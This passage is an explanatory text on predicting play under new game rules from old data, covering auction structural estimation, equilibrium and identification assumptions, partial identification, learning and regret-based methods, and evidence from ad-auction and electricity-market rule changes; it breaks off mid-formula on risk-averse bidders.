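# Predicting play under new rules: equilibrium, identification and uniqueness assumptions, and what to do when they fail

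## How play under new rules is predicted from play under old ones

Counterfactual prediction in games means using records of how people played under one set of rules to infer how they would play under another. For example, a seller with years of bids from first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays that bid, may want to know how much they would earn from second-price auctions, where the winner pays only the second-highest bid. A school district may have families' ranked lists from one assignment procedure and be considering another. Here, the *old game* is the one that produced all the data, and the *new game* is the one whose outcome the analyst wants to predict.

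People chose their recorded actions because of the old rules, so we can't predict play under new rules by assuming those actions stay the same. In a first-price auction, for example, a bidder might offer $50 for a painting worth $100 to them because the winner pays their own bid. We shouldn't expect the same bid under second-price rules, where bidding low doesn't reduce the price a winner pays and only raises the risk of losing the painting at a price the bidder would have been glad to pay.

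Economists met this problem early in the study of government policy. Jacob Marschak argued in 1953 that predicting the effect of a tax nobody has yet levied requires knowing the supply and demand behaviour behind past prices, not just the prices themselves. In 1976 the macroeconomist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, credited Marschak with the point and used it to criticise the large forecasting models of the day. Economists simulated new policies with these models while holding fixed the relationships fitted to past data, such as the share of after-tax income that households spend. But that share can change with policy, because households take policy into account when deciding how much to spend. If the government announces a temporary tax surcharge, households that spend according to their long-run income will barely cut back. Their spending then jumps as a share of after-tax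 income, and a forecast based on the old share is immediately wrong.

Lucas added that a model's good forecasting record under an unchanged policy is no evidence that it can predict the effects of a policy change. Similarly, an analyst who knows the exact distribution of past bids in a first-price auction can forecast next week's auction very well, but cannot predict from that distribution alone what a second-price auction would earn.

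Old behaviour can sometimes predict behaviour under new rules directly, if the analyst looks at the right people. Todd and Wolpin (2006), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of Social Programs*, consider a subsidy that multiplies wages. If the subsidy adds 20%, a worker on $10 an hour faces the same choice as an unsubsidised worker with the same assets on $12, so the hours that unsubsidised workers on $12 choose are the prediction for workers on $10 once they receive the subsidy. The analyst doesn't have to specify anyone's preferences, but the two groups must have similar tastes on average, and the subsidy must affect how people feel about working only through their pay. Games rarely offer such a match, because players in a new game face both new rules and opponents who have changed their behaviour in response, and quite possibly nobody in the old data was ever in that position.

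The analyst therefore has to find something that stays the same when the rules change, and use it to predict behaviour under the new rules. Todd and Wolpin (2023) call this requirement structural invariance. In the games considered here, the analyst assumes that the players' private characteristics stay the same.

### Games, types and equilibrium

The definitions below follow *Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction* (Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer, 2019), which states the method's assumptions more explicitly than most people who use it do.

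A player's *type* is that player's private characteristics, which the analyst never sees. In an auction, it is the value the bidder puts on the object. Each player draws a type independently from the *type distribution*, F, which describes how types are spread over the population. A *game* consists of the players, the actions open to them, and a payoff for each player that depends on everybody's actions and that player's own type. Other players' types affect this payoff only through their actions. A *strategy* is a rule that assigns an action to every type, such as "bid half of what the object is worth to you".

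Write U(a, θ) for the average payoff to a player of type θ who takes action a while everyone else follows their own strategies. The average runs over the types the others might have. A set of strategies σ, one for each player, is a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* if each player's strategy satisfies, for every type θ that can occur and every alternative action a,

U(σ(θ), θ) ≥ U(a, θ).

In equilibrium, each type does as well as it can on average, given how the others play. Suppose a bidder in a first-price auction values the object at 0.80, bids 0.40, and loses to a bid of 0.45. A bid of 0.46 would have been better in hindsight, but this does not violate equilibrium. The bidder had to choose without knowing who would turn up, and 0.40 may well have been the best bid on average against all the rivals the bidder might have faced.

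### From bids to values to revenue

The usual method, which economists call structural estimation, starts by treating each observed action as a best reply to the observed distribution of actions. The analyst then works out which types would have found those actions best, which gives the type distribution, and solves the new game for players with those types.

The analyst can avoid solving the old game by treating actions as best replies to *observed* actions. Other players' types matter only through their actions, which are in the data, so the analyst knows what each player faced without knowing anyone's type.

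Here is the method at work on the simplest auction there is. Two bidders compete for one object in a first-price auction. Their values are uniform on [0,1], meaning that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, but the analyst doesn't know this. The analyst only sees bids, and finds them spread evenly between 0 and 1/2. Against such a rival, a bid of b wins with probability 2b. A bidder with value v who bids b keeps v − b on winning, and so expects

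(v − b) × 2b,

which is largest at b = v/2. Read in the other direction, a bid of b must have come from a bidder with value 2b. The analyst doubles every bid, and out comes a set of values spread evenly over [0,1], which is the truth.

It is worth checking one bid by hand. A bid of 0.30 should mean a value of 0.60. With that value, bidding 0.30 yields 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.180 on average, while bidding 0.25 or 0.35 yields 0.175. Could the bidder's value have been 0.70 instead? Then 0.30 would yield 0.240 and 0.35 would yield 0.245, so a bidder who optimises would have bid 0.35. (The difference is tiny, and this becomes a problem once the analyst stops insisting on perfect optimisation.)

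Doubling is special to this example, but the logic isn't. If G(b) is the probability that the rival bids below b, and g(b) is the corresponding density, then the best bid for value v satisfies

v = b + G(b)/g(b).

Everything on the right-hand side comes from the bids. When the bids are evenly spread, G(b) = 2b and g(b) = 2, so the second term equals b and the value is twice the bid.

Now for the new game. The seller is considering a second-price auction with a reserve price r, a floor below which no bid can win. If only one bid clears the reserve, the winner pays r, and if both do, the winner pays the lower bid. A bidder's own bid now decides whether they win but not what they pay, so they can do no better than to bid their value. (The second-price auction has other, odder equilibria as well; the calculation here assumes truthful bidding.) Expected revenue then comes from two cases:

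- Exactly one value exceeds r, with probability 2r(1 − r), and the seller gets r.
- Both values exceed r, with probability (1 − r)², and the seller gets the lower of the two, which averages (1 + 2r)/3.

When neither value reaches r the seller keeps the object and earns nothing. Adding up gives

revenue = 2r²(1 − r) + (1 − r)²(1 + 2r)/3 = 1/3 + r² − 4r³/3.

With no reserve, expected revenue is 1/3, the same as in the old first-price auction, so changing the payment rule alone gains the seller nothing. In the old auction, the higher of the two values averaged 2/3, and the winner paid half of their value. A reserve of 1/2 raises expected revenue by a quarter, to 5/12, but leaves the object unsold one time in four.

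Compare this with the shortcut of running the old bids through the new rules.

| Reserve price | Revenue if people kept bidding half their value | Revenue if people bid their value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 0.25 | 0.208 | 0.375 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.417 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.333 |

The shortcut gets the amounts wrong and also leads to the wrong decision. The seller's best reserve is 1/2, but an analyst who relied on the shortcut would recommend 1/4 and warn that 1/2 would be ruinous, since no old bid exceeded 1/2.

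### What has to be true for this to work

Peysakhovich and colleagues number the assumptions as follows.

1. Equilibrium: the data come from a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the old game, and play in the new game will also form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.
2. Identification: for any possible type distribution and an equilibrium that goes with it, there is no other type distribution and equilibrium that would produce the same distribution of actions.
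3. Uniqueness: given the type distribution, the new game has exactly one Bayesian Nash equilibrium.
4. Specification: the payoffs that the analyst has written down, for both games, are the players' actual payoffs.

The analyst assumes equilibrium in both the old game and the new one. Assuming it in the old game lets the analyst treat a bid of 0.30 as a best reply and double it to recover the bidder's value. Without that assumption, the bid might be a habit or a mistake, and there would be no reason to double it. Assuming equilibrium in the new game lets the analyst take the last step, from values to predicted bids. An analyst could recover every value perfectly, solve the second-price auction correctly, and still be wrong for months if bidders kept shading their bids out of habit. The left-hand column of revenues in the table would then be the right one, at least for a while.

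The identification assumption lets the analyst infer types from actions. It holds in the first-price example because each bid between 0 and 1/2 is the best bid for exactly one value. The assumption concerns pairs of a type distribution and an equilibrium, so it also fails if two populations with different distributions of values play different equilibria but produce the same distribution of actions. Type distributions that produce the same distribution of observed actions are *observationally equivalent*, and the analyst cannot use the data to choose between them. As stated, the assumption is stronger than any one application needs, because it rules out observationally equivalent distributions for every possible population, while the analyst only cares about the population that generated the data.

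Solving the new game gives a single prediction only if the game has a unique equilibrium. If it has several, even exact knowledge of the type distribution leaves several predictions. Analysts often leave this uniqueness assumption unstated. In the survey *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria*, de Paula (2012) points out that the classical approach to economic data assumes a model predicts one outcome for each value of the unobserved variables. Many models of strategic interaction don't satisfy that assumption.

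The prediction depends on specifying the payoffs correctly, because the analyst uses the old payoffs to infer types and the new payoffs to predict behaviour. A mistake in the payoffs matters if the change of rules affects the part that the analyst got wrong. Suppose that winners have to collect the object themselves, at a cost of 0.10, and the analyst doesn't know this. Doubling the bids then recovers each bidder's value minus 0.10. If winners of the new auction must also collect, the prediction is still right, because value minus collection cost determines their bids there. If the new rules include free delivery, however, everyone bids 0.10 more than the analyst expects, and a second-price auction with no reserve earns 0.433 instead of the predicted 0.333.

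The prediction also assumes that the type distribution is the same in both games. Peysakhovich and colleagues build this into their set-up by using a single F for the old rules and the new. This is the structural invariance discussed above, and it can fail in ordinary ways. If a switch to second-price rules attracts professional dealers who did not bid in the old auction, the values recovered from the old bids will not describe the new group of bidders. This is in effect Lucas's objection, applied to the type distribution rather than to behavior.

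Peysakhovich and colleagues say that the first three assumptions are rarely satisfied exactly, and that the specification assumption is rarely completely true. This seems right, so it is worth taking the assumptions one at a time and asking how much each failure worsens the predictions.

### What more data can and cannot fix

The worked example assumed that the analyst knew the whole distribution of bids, but in practice the analyst has only a sample. Suppose the analyst doubles 1,000 bids to recover the bidders' values, then estimates the revenue of a second-price auction without a reserve by averaging the lower value over all possible pairs. The true revenue is 0.333, and the estimate's standard error, the typical size of its error due to chance, is about 0.009. With 100,000 bids, the standard error falls to about 0.0009. The remedy for this sampling error is more data of the same kind.

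Failure of identification is a different problem, because more data of the same kind does not solve it. Suppose the seller had never held auctions, and had instead offered copies of the object to one customer after another at a fixed price of 1/2, recording only who bought. Customers' values are again uniform on [0,1], so half of them buy. The analyst knows this share to within a standard error of 0.016 after 1,000 customers, and 0.0005 after a million. Now suppose the analyst wants to predict the share who would buy at a price of 1/4. Everyone who bought at 1/2 would also buy at 1/4, so the share is at least 1/2. The other customers have values below 1/2, but the records would be the same whether all of those values were above 1/4 or none were. As far as the analyst can tell, the share could be anything from 1/2 to 1, however many customers are recorded.

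A quantity is *point identified* if exactly one value of it is compatible with the data and the model. The share of customers who buy at 1/2 is point identified. If several values are compatible, the quantity is *partially identified*, and those values form its *identified set*. For the share who would buy at 1/4, the identified set is the interval from 1/2 to 1. These definitions assume unlimited data, so whether a quantity is identified does not depend on the size of the sample.

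To shrink an identified set, the analyst needs either a different kind of data (a week of sales at a price of 1/4 would be enough here) or a further assumption, such as that values are uniform. Adding an assumption is easier than collecting new data, but the analyst can't confirm it from the sales records.

De Paula notes that even a wide identified set can be informative about the question that prompted the research, and here it is. At a price of 1/4, revenue per customer can't exceed 1/4, even if everybody buys. The seller already earns 1/4 per customer, because half the customers pay 1/2. So the price cut cannot raise revenue, whatever the unseen values are.

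Standard errors and identified sets are both calculated as if the model were correct. Peysakhovich and colleagues stress that standard errors measure only the variation due to limited data, and they propose separate bounds for the error that comes from a model that is only approximately true. In the collection-cost example, an analyst with 100,000 bids who didn't know about the cost would predict that the auction with free delivery earns 0.333, with a standard error of about 0.001. It would actually earn 0.433, so the prediction would be off by about 100 times the standard error.

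## The assumption that players are in equilibrium, before and after

The equilibrium assumption applies to both the old game and the new one, but an analyst can have good reason to believe it about the old game and very little to believe it about the new one.

In either game, assuming equilibrium goes further than assuming that players are rational. Rational players do as well as they can given what they believe the others will do, and equilibrium also requires those beliefs to be correct. Aguirregabiria (2008), in *Comment*, cites a theorem of Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger that rational players will have equilibrium beliefs if they know each other's payoffs, know that everyone is rational, and have common knowledge of what each expects the others to do. Common knowledge means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Few real bidders could meet these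 conditions by reasoning alone.

Wrong beliefs can spoil a prediction even when every player is rational. In the earlier first-price auction with two bidders and values spread evenly over [0,1], suppose each bidder mistakenly thinks there are two rivals. Each bidder's best bid is then two-thirds of their value, if they expect the rivals to bid that way too. The analyst sees two bids per auction, spread evenly between 0 and 2/3, and doubles each bid to infer the bidder's value, assuming it is a best reply to a single rival. The inferred values run up to 4/3, so the analyst predicts that a second-price auction with no reserve will earn 0.444, when it will actually earn 0.333.

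That mistake probably wouldn't last many auctions. A bidder who keeps offering 0.40 expects to win 36% of the time but wins 60% of the time, and can notice the difference without knowing any game theory. Repetition can therefore correct beliefs about the old game. It helps much less with the new game, because nobody has played it yet, and how rivals bid under the old rules may be a poor guide to how they will bid under the new ones.

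How much the equilibrium assumption matters after a rule change depends on the new rules. If an auction switches from first-price to second-price, bidding one's value is a best reply to anything rivals might do, so a bidder who understands the rules doesn't need correct beliefs about rivals' bids. A switch from second-price to first-price is harder to predict, because the best bid then depends on what the others bid.

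### What rationality alone implies

In *The Identification Power of Equilibrium in Simple Games*, Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer (2008) asked how much an analyst can still learn by assuming that players are rational but not that their beliefs are correct. In their simplest case, two firms decide whether to enter a market. A firm that stays out earns nothing. A firm that enters earns t if it is alone and t − d if its rival also enters, so d is the loss from competition. Each firm has its own t, and both firms know both values. The analyst sees only which firms entered in each of many separate markets.

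Let d be 2. A firm with t = 3 makes at least 1 by entering, so it enters whatever it expects its rival to do. A firm with a negative t stays out. A firm with t = 1 that enters makes 1 if the rival stays out and loses 1 if the rival enters, so either choice can be rational.

Suppose a firm with t = 3 faces a firm with t = 1. If we assume only that each firm is rational (level-1 rationality), the weaker firm might enter or stay out. If each firm also knows that the other is rational (level-2 rationality), the weaker firm can work out that its rival will enter, so it stays out. Strategies that survive every further round of this reasoning are called *rationalizable*. When both firms have t = 1, further rounds rule nothing out. Each can enter believing that the other won't, so all four outcomes are rationalizable, including the one where both enter and lose money.

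In this last case, exactly one firm enters in two of the equilibria. In a third, each firm enters with probability 1/2, so any of the four outcomes can occur. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer conclude that level-2 rationality and equilibrium allow the same outcomes in this game, unless the analyst also assumes that firms never randomise.

With that extra assumption, equilibrium is much more informative. In one simulation, Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer drew each t from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation 1, and set d at 0.5 for both firms. If the draws are independent and the firms never randomise, both enter only when both values of t are at least 0.5, which happens in 9.5% of markets. An analyst who assumes this kind of equilibrium, and that d is the same for both firms, can infer from the 9.5% that d is 0.5. An analyst who assumes only level-1 rationality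 has to allow that some of those firms entered because they wrongly expected to be alone, and can conclude only that d is at least 0.5. When Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer let d differ between the firms, assuming equilibrium still narrowed the losses to a small region around their true values, while assuming only rationality gave just lower limits.

Suppose the government now pays each entrant a subsidy of 0.5, and the analyst wants to predict the share of markets that both firms will enter.

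| What the analyst assumes | Predicted share of markets with both firms |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium without randomising, in both games | 25% |
| d is known to be 0.5, and each firm is rational and knows the other is | 25% to 29% |
| d is known to be 0.5, and each firm is rational | 25% to 48% |
| Each firm is rational, and d comes from the old data | 0% to 48% |

The two middle rows illustrate Aguirregabiria's point about this approach. Even when the analyst knows the payoffs exactly, behaviour in the new game is only partially identified, because players could hold any beliefs there that rationality allows. The width of the range of possible behaviour depends heavily on whether firms think about each other's reasoning.

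Assuming only rationality is less informative in first-price auctions. If every positive bid has some chance of winning, a rational bidder never bids above their value, so a bid of 0.30 implies a value of at least 0.30. If bidders also know that their rivals are rational and that values are uniform, the lower limit rises to about 0.33. The only upper limit is the highest possible value, since someone who values the object at 0.90 might bid 0.30 if they believe the rival will bid very little. Under equilibrium, the same bid implied a value of exactly 0.60. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer doubt that an analyst would want to drop equilibrium here, because so little can be learned about values without it.

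### Testing for equilibrium in the old game

If an analyst relies on the assumption that players were in equilibrium in the old game, it would be good to test it. This can be difficult because a game may have several equilibria, and the analyst usually doesn't know the equilibrium selection rule, which is the probabilities with which players end up in each. *An ordinal approach to the empirical analysis of games* (Lazzati, Quah and Shirai, 2023) gives a test that works whatever the rule is, provided players don't randomise.

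For two firms, the test assumes that entry becomes more attractive as the market grows and less attractive if the rival enters. The analyst lists every pattern of behaviour a pair of firms could show across the observed market conditions and removes those that are inconsistent with equilibrium. For example, two firms that both enter a small market cannot both stay out of a large one, because each was willing to enter the small market alongside its rival and would be at least as willing to enter the large one. The analyst then checks whether some mixture of the remaining patterns reproduces the observed frequencies. The selection rule doesn't matter because the list includes patterns in which a pair moves from one equilibrium to another.

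Lazzati and colleagues applied the test to 7,882 airline routes, treating low-cost carriers as one firm and all other airlines as the second. They sorted the routes into eight groups by market size and each firm's presence at the airports. With four possible outcomes in each group, there are 65,536 patterns, and only 482 are compatible with equilibrium. The best mixture of those 482 didn't fit the data perfectly, but chance alone would produce a misfit at least that large about 14% of the time, so the data passed the test.

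Because the test excludes more than 99% of the patterns, passing it is some evidence that firms were in equilibrium, but it doesn't prove that they were. The test also assumes that the mix of firms' preferences is the same in all eight groups, so the data could have failed because that assumption was wrong, even if firms were in equilibrium. And no test on old data can show that firms would reach equilibrium under new rules.

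### How long adjustment takes

The best evidence on this comes from markets where the rules actually changed. Web publishers sell much of their advertising space in automated auctions, one for each ad shown. They traditionally used second-price auctions, but in recent years many switched to first-price. *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (Goke, Weintraub and colleagues, 2021, revised July 2026) studies four of these switches on an exchange run by the company Xandr. Each time, some publishers switched while others kept the old format, so the researchers could compare price changes in the two groups.

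If bidders went straight to the new equilibrium, they would bid below their values from the first day, and the average price would immediately settle at its new level, which in the two-bidder example is the same as the old one, 1/3. If they instead kept bidding their full values, the average price in that example would double.

Goke and colleagues compared the switching publishers with the comparison group in two ways. The simple version uses all publishers in the comparison group. The reweighted version gives more weight to those whose earlier prices had moved similarly to the switchers' prices.

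| Switch | Publishers switching | Price jump, simple comparison (next day) | Price jump, reweighted comparison (first week) | What happened to the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 160 | 73% | 43% | Mostly still there after two months |
| September 2019 | 44 | 34% | 25% | Gone or nearly gone in about ten weeks |
| April 2020 | 15 | 41% | 25% | Faded within a month on the simple comparison, but took about 15 weeks on the reweighted one |
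| June 2020 | 1 | 63% | None detectable | Faded within a month on the simple comparison |

Goke and colleagues interpret this as bidders shading their bids too little at first and then learning to shade more. In the two-bidder example, the seller would see a jump of about a third if bidders offered two-thirds of their values instead of half. Each request for bids stated the auction format, so bidders weren't simply unaware of the change.

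The reading is plausible, though the data contain average prices rather than individual bids. In some versions of the analysis, prices rose again ten weeks after the September 2019 switch, and the researchers have no clear explanation. But Goke and colleagues also describe a study by Alcobendas and Zeithammer, who had individual bids from one publisher that switched in 2019 and found that bidders were still shading too little for about half of the ads three months later. A seller who judged the new format after a month would have credited it with a gain that was temporary in at least some of these cases.

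Power stations in a British electricity market took years to adjust to new rules. National Grid, which runs the transmission network, pays stations to stand ready to change their output at short notice, a service called frequency response. Until November 2005, stations had to provide it at a fixed price. After that, each station set its own price every month, and National Grid chose among the stations. *Just Starting Out* (Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes, 2018) follows the market for its first six years.

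The average price rose from £3.1 per megawatt-hour to £7.2 by February 2007, then fell to £4.8 by May 2009. It then stayed between £4.3 and £5.1 until the data end in October 2011, which Doraszelski and colleagues find consistent with equilibrium. They attribute the earlier swings to firms learning about demand and about each other, because demand and the set of competitors had been fairly stable for the first three and a half years. The market took three and a half to four years to settle. An analyst who correctly calculated the eventual equilibrium in 2005 would have been about right for 2010 but would have underestimated the price in early 2007, which was roughly 50% higher.

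Progress may have been slow partly because mistakes cost the firms little. For most of the ten largest firms, bids were on average 14% to 24% away from the best bids in hindsight, but the researchers estimate that this cost no firm more than about 8% of its profit, and most of them much less. A firm that loses so little has no great reason to hire somebody to improve its bids.

Doraszelski and colleagues also replaced equilibrium with models of learning. Firms in these models expect rivals to bid as they have in the past, with more weight on recent months, and re-estimate demand as new data arrive. From 2007 to 2009, the best of these models predicted bids noticeably better than equilibrium did, and they led to roughly the prices at which the market settled. After that, equilibrium predicted bids about as well. The researchers didn't model the first phase, when some firms were experimenting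 and others were copying. They also chose the best learning models by comparing them with bids in the new market, which an analyst forecasting before the change can't do.

### Inferring values from bidders with low regret

If bidders were also still learning under the old rules, their recorded bids weren't all best replies, and the analyst can't convert them into values one by one. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) replaces equilibrium with the weaker assumption that bidders have low regret over time. *Regret* is how much more a bidder could have earned per auction by making the same bid every time, with that bid chosen optimally in hindsight. Many simple learning methods push regret towards zero over a long series of auctions, and they don't require a bidder to have correct beliefs about anyone.

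For example, suppose a bidder in the first-price auction faces bids spread evenly between 0 and 1/2 and alternates between bidding 0.25 and 0.35. The analyst doesn't know the bidder's value, v, but assumes it stays the same.

1. Work out what the bidder earned, for any possible v. The bid of 0.25 wins half the time and the bid of 0.35 wins 70% of the time, so the average is 0.6v − 0.185.
2. Work out what the best fixed bid would have earned. That bid is v/2, and it earns v²/2.
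3. Subtract to get the regret for each possible value: v²/2 − 0.6v + 0.185.
4. Keep the values for which regret is low enough to be believable.

Regret is smallest at v = 0.60, where it is 0.005. Treating each bid as a best reply would have given two contradictory values, 0.50 and 0.70. If the analyst allows regret of up to 0.01, every value from 0.50 to 0.70 is possible. So the value is partially identified, and the identified set grows as the analyst allows more regret.

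*An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) estimates each bidder's value as the one with the least regret, so it does not have to choose a limit. This estimate was unique for 119 of the 120 bidders in its data, but a bidder's true value need not be the one with the least regret.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied their method to Microsoft's auctions for search advertising. It gives the analyst values, not a prediction, because the analyst still has to say how people will bid under the new rules. Assuming low regret there too may not be enough. In a second-price auction with values between 0 and 1, suppose one bidder always bids 1 and the other always bids 0. The high bidder wins every time and pays nothing, and the low bidder could win only by paying at least 1. Neither has any regret, and the seller earns nothing. (This is also one of the odd equilibria that the assumption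 of truthful bidding rules out.)

A sharper prediction requires assuming that players use a particular learning method. *Advancing Ad Auction Realism* (2023) uses a learning model to infer bidders' values from a large online shop's bid data, in a way that doesn't depend on the auction format. An analyst can then run the same learning method under the new rules to predict bids. The prediction's accuracy depends on the choice of method, but it is somewhat encouraging that Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, found that models of low-regret learning predicted bids in Bing's ad auctions better than equilibrium-based models did.

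### Estimating beliefs that may be wrong

Researchers can also keep the assumption that players respond optimally to their beliefs, and estimate those beliefs along with the payoffs. Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020) do this for games in which firms' choices affect their future profits.

Firm A is deciding whether to enter a market. It expects to earn a − dB, minus a private cost that it alone observes, where B is the probability it assigns to its rival entering. The private cost follows a standard normal distribution. The analyst also needs something that affects the rival's decision but not A's profit directly, such as the rival's own costs. This is called an exclusion restriction. Suppose the data look like this:

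| Rival's costs | Rival enters | A enters | Implied a − dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 27% | −0.6 |
| Middle | 50% | 34% | −0.4 |
| High | 20% | 73% | 0.6 |

The last column comes from A's own entry rate. For instance, a standard normal cost is below −0.6 about 27% of the time.

Since a and d are the same in every row, only A's beliefs can explain the changes in the last column. The value in that column rises by 1.2 from low to high costs, six times its rise from low to middle costs. But the rival's actual entry rate falls by 60 points from low to high and 30 points from low to middle, a ratio of two. If A's beliefs were correct, the two ratios would match, so A must be wrong about the rival's entry rate for at least one cost level.

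This test can miss mistaken beliefs. If A believed the rival's entry rates were 65%, 50% and 35%, the ratio would be two, the same as with correct beliefs, so A would pass despite being wrong in two of the three rows.

To recover the payoffs, the analyst needs to know A's beliefs in some of the rows. Say a survey of managers shows that A is right about rivals with low and high costs. Then 1.2 = 0.6d, so d is 2 and a is 1. The middle row now gives B = 0.7, so A expects these rivals to enter 70% of the time when they actually enter 50% of the time. An analyst who had assumed correct beliefs and used only the low and middle rows would have estimated d at 0.67, a third of its true value. Aguirregabiria, in a discussion paper, extends this kind of reasoning to competition in prices and quantities, and to auctions.

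Even then, the analyst has estimated A's beliefs about the rival under the old rules. Suppose the government offers both firms a subsidy of 0.5. In a market where the rival has middling costs, A will enter with probability 54% if it still expects the rival to enter 70% of the time. If A could believe anything, that probability could be anywhere from 31% to 93%. It might be reasonable to keep the old belief when forecasting the first few weeks, and to solve for an equilibrium with the corrected payoffs when forecasting several years out. But the analyst can't learn from the old data how quickly A will move from the old belief to the equilibrium one.

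## When observed play does not reveal the players' types

Even if everyone in the old game was in equilibrium, the analyst may be unable to recover their types. In equilibrium, each type distribution leads to some distribution of actions. If this map is one-to-one, types are identified, and the analyst can infer the type distribution from the distribution of actions. With the fixed price of 1/2, the map was far from one-to-one, because any distribution with half of the customers' values above 1/2 led to the same sales records.

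Athey and Haile (2001), in *Identification of Standard Auction Models*, distinguish identification from testability. A model is testable if some distributions of actions could not have come from it. Suppose bidders in sealed second-price auctions know their own values, and those values may be correlated in any way. Everybody bids their value, so an analyst who sees every bid knows every value, and the model is identified. But it isn't testable, because any set of bids would fit it. An analyst can therefore recover a complete set of types from a wrong model without any sign in the bids that the model is wrong.

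### Recovering values from first-price bids

The best-known success is the first-price auction. *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First-price Auctions* (Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong, 2000) showed that an analyst who knows the bids and the number of bidders can recover the distribution of values without assuming its shape. Its formula extends the two-bidder rule v = b + G(b)/g(b) to any number of bidders n, and it comes from the bidder's trade-off between a higher chance of winning and a smaller profit from winning.

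1. Let G(b) be the probability that any one rival bids below b, and g(b) the density. Rivals bid independently, so a bid of b beats all n − 1 of them with probability G(b)ⁿ⁻¹. A bidder with value v expects (v − b)G(b)ⁿ⁻¹.
2. Raising the bid slightly means paying more in every auction the bidder would have won anyway. Per unit of increase, this costs G(b)ⁿ⁻¹.
3. It also means winning more often, which is worth (v − b)(n − 1)G(b)ⁿ⁻²g(b).
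4. At the best bid the cost equals the gain. Solving for v gives

v = b + G(b)/((n − 1)g(b)).

The last term is the amount by which the bidder shades. For two bidders whose bids are uniform on [0, 1/2], this term equals b and the value is 2b, as before. If the same bids had come from auctions with three bidders, the value would be 1.5b, and a bid of 0.30 would imply a value of 0.45 instead of 0.60. So the analyst has to know the number of bidders to infer values from bids.

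If values are independent, though, the analyst needs only the winning bids. With two bidders, the winning bid is below 0.30 only if both bids are, so if 36% of winning bids are below 0.30, 60% of all bids must be.

The formula depends on several premises:

- Each bidder knows what the object is worth to them, and would not change their mind on learning what the others know.
- Bidders draw their values independently from the same distribution, and all use the same equilibrium strategy.
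- Bidders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain.
- Bidders and analyst both know how many people are bidding, and no reserve price keeps anyone out.
- The auctions are alike, apart from differences that the analyst can observe and adjust for.

The analyst can check some of this. Bids within an auction should be independent of each other, and the inferred value should rise with the bid, because in equilibrium people with higher values bid more. Suppose that in two-bidder auctions 40% of bids are spread evenly between 0 and 0.40, and the other 60% are spread evenly between 0.40 and 0.60. The formula turns a bid of 0.39 into a value of 0.78, and a bid of 0.41 into a value of 0.55, so these bids fail the second check. A risk-neutral bidder with a value of 0.78 wouldn't have bid 0.39, which earns 0.152 on average, when a bid of 0.50 earns 0.196.

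This check is weak because, as Athey and Haile point out, inferred values also rise with bids under many natural alternatives to the model. Bids spread evenly between 0 and 1/2 pass it, for example, but at least two other kinds of bidder could have produced them.

### Types who never bid

Peysakhovich and colleagues show how identification fails in an example where a seller has been running second-price auctions with a reserve of 1/2 for two potential bidders with values uniform on [0,1]. People with values above 1/2 bid their value. The rest stay away or submit bids too low to count.

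The analyst can use these bids to recover the distribution of values above 1/2. If the number of potential bidders is the same in every auction, the analyst can also work out how many stayed out. Say nobody bids in a quarter of the auctions, one person bids in half, and two bid in the remaining quarter. The number of bidders has an average of 1 and a variance of 1/2. If there are p potential bidders and each stays out with probability s, the average is p(1 − s) and the variance is p(1 − s)s. Dividing the variance by the average gives s = 1/2, so p = 2. But the bids contain no information about how values are distributed below 1/2.

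The seller wants to know what expected revenue would be with no reserve. The winner would pay the lower of the two values. In a quarter of auctions, both values exceed 1/2 and the lower one averages 2/3, which contributes 1/6 to expected revenue. In the other three-quarters, the price would be a value the analyst has never seen. If all of those values are 0, expected revenue is 1/6. If they are all just below 1/2, they add about 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, and expected revenue is about 13/24, compared with the true figure of 1/3.

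| New reserve price | Revenue compatible with the bids | True revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 to 0.542 | 0.333 |
| 0.25 | 0.292 to 0.542 | 0.375 |
| 0.50 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| 0.75 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The seller now earns 0.417, so dropping the reserve could cut revenue by 60% or raise it by 30%. But the analyst can predict exactly the effect of a higher reserve, because bidders with values below 1/2 could not win at the higher price.

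An analyst who uses standard software may never notice the problem. Peysakhovich and colleagues simulated bids from this auction and ran maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the types that best explain the data. All the unseen values explain the data equally well, so the procedure picked among them at random and still returned a single revenue figure for each reserve. Assuming that the unseen values are also uniformly distributed would give a single figure too, and here it would be the right one, but it would come entirely from the assumption.

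### Bidders who dislike risk

Go back to the two-bidder first-price auction, with bids uniform on [0, 1/2]. Risk-neutral bidders with values uniform on [0,1] would bid this way. Suppose instead that bidders are risk-averse, and that a gain of x is worth √x to them, so they need four times the money to be twice as satisfied. A bidder with value v now chooses b to maximise

√(v − b) × 2b,

and the best choice is b = 2v/3. These bidders shade less, because they would rather win a smaller gain more often. A bid of 0.30 now implies a value of 0.45, and bids uniform on [0, 1/2] imply values uniform on [0, 3/4].

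The two populations produce the same distribution of bids in the first-price auction, but they would bid differently in a second-price auction. Bidding one's value is optimal there even for a risk-averse bidder, so with no reserve price the seller would earn the average of the lower value, which is 1/3 for the risk-neutral population and 1/4 for the risk-averse one. The seller earned an average of 1/3 in the first-price auction, so the switch would leave average revenue unchanged if the bidders are risk-neutral and reduce it by a quarter if they are risk-averse.

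A reserve price makes the mistake worse. An analyst who assumes risk neutrality would recommend a second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2 and predict revenue of 0.417, a rise of 25%. If the bidders are the risk-averse ones, only a third of them have values above 1/2. The seller then earns 0.287, a fall of 14%.

Campo, Guerre and colleagues (2002), in *Semiparametric Estimation of First-Price Auctions with Risk Averse Bidders*, show that this problem is general. In a common family of preferences, a gain of x is worth x¹⁻ᶜ, where c measures risk aversion and runs from 0 (risk-neutral) up to but not including 1. The formula for values becomes

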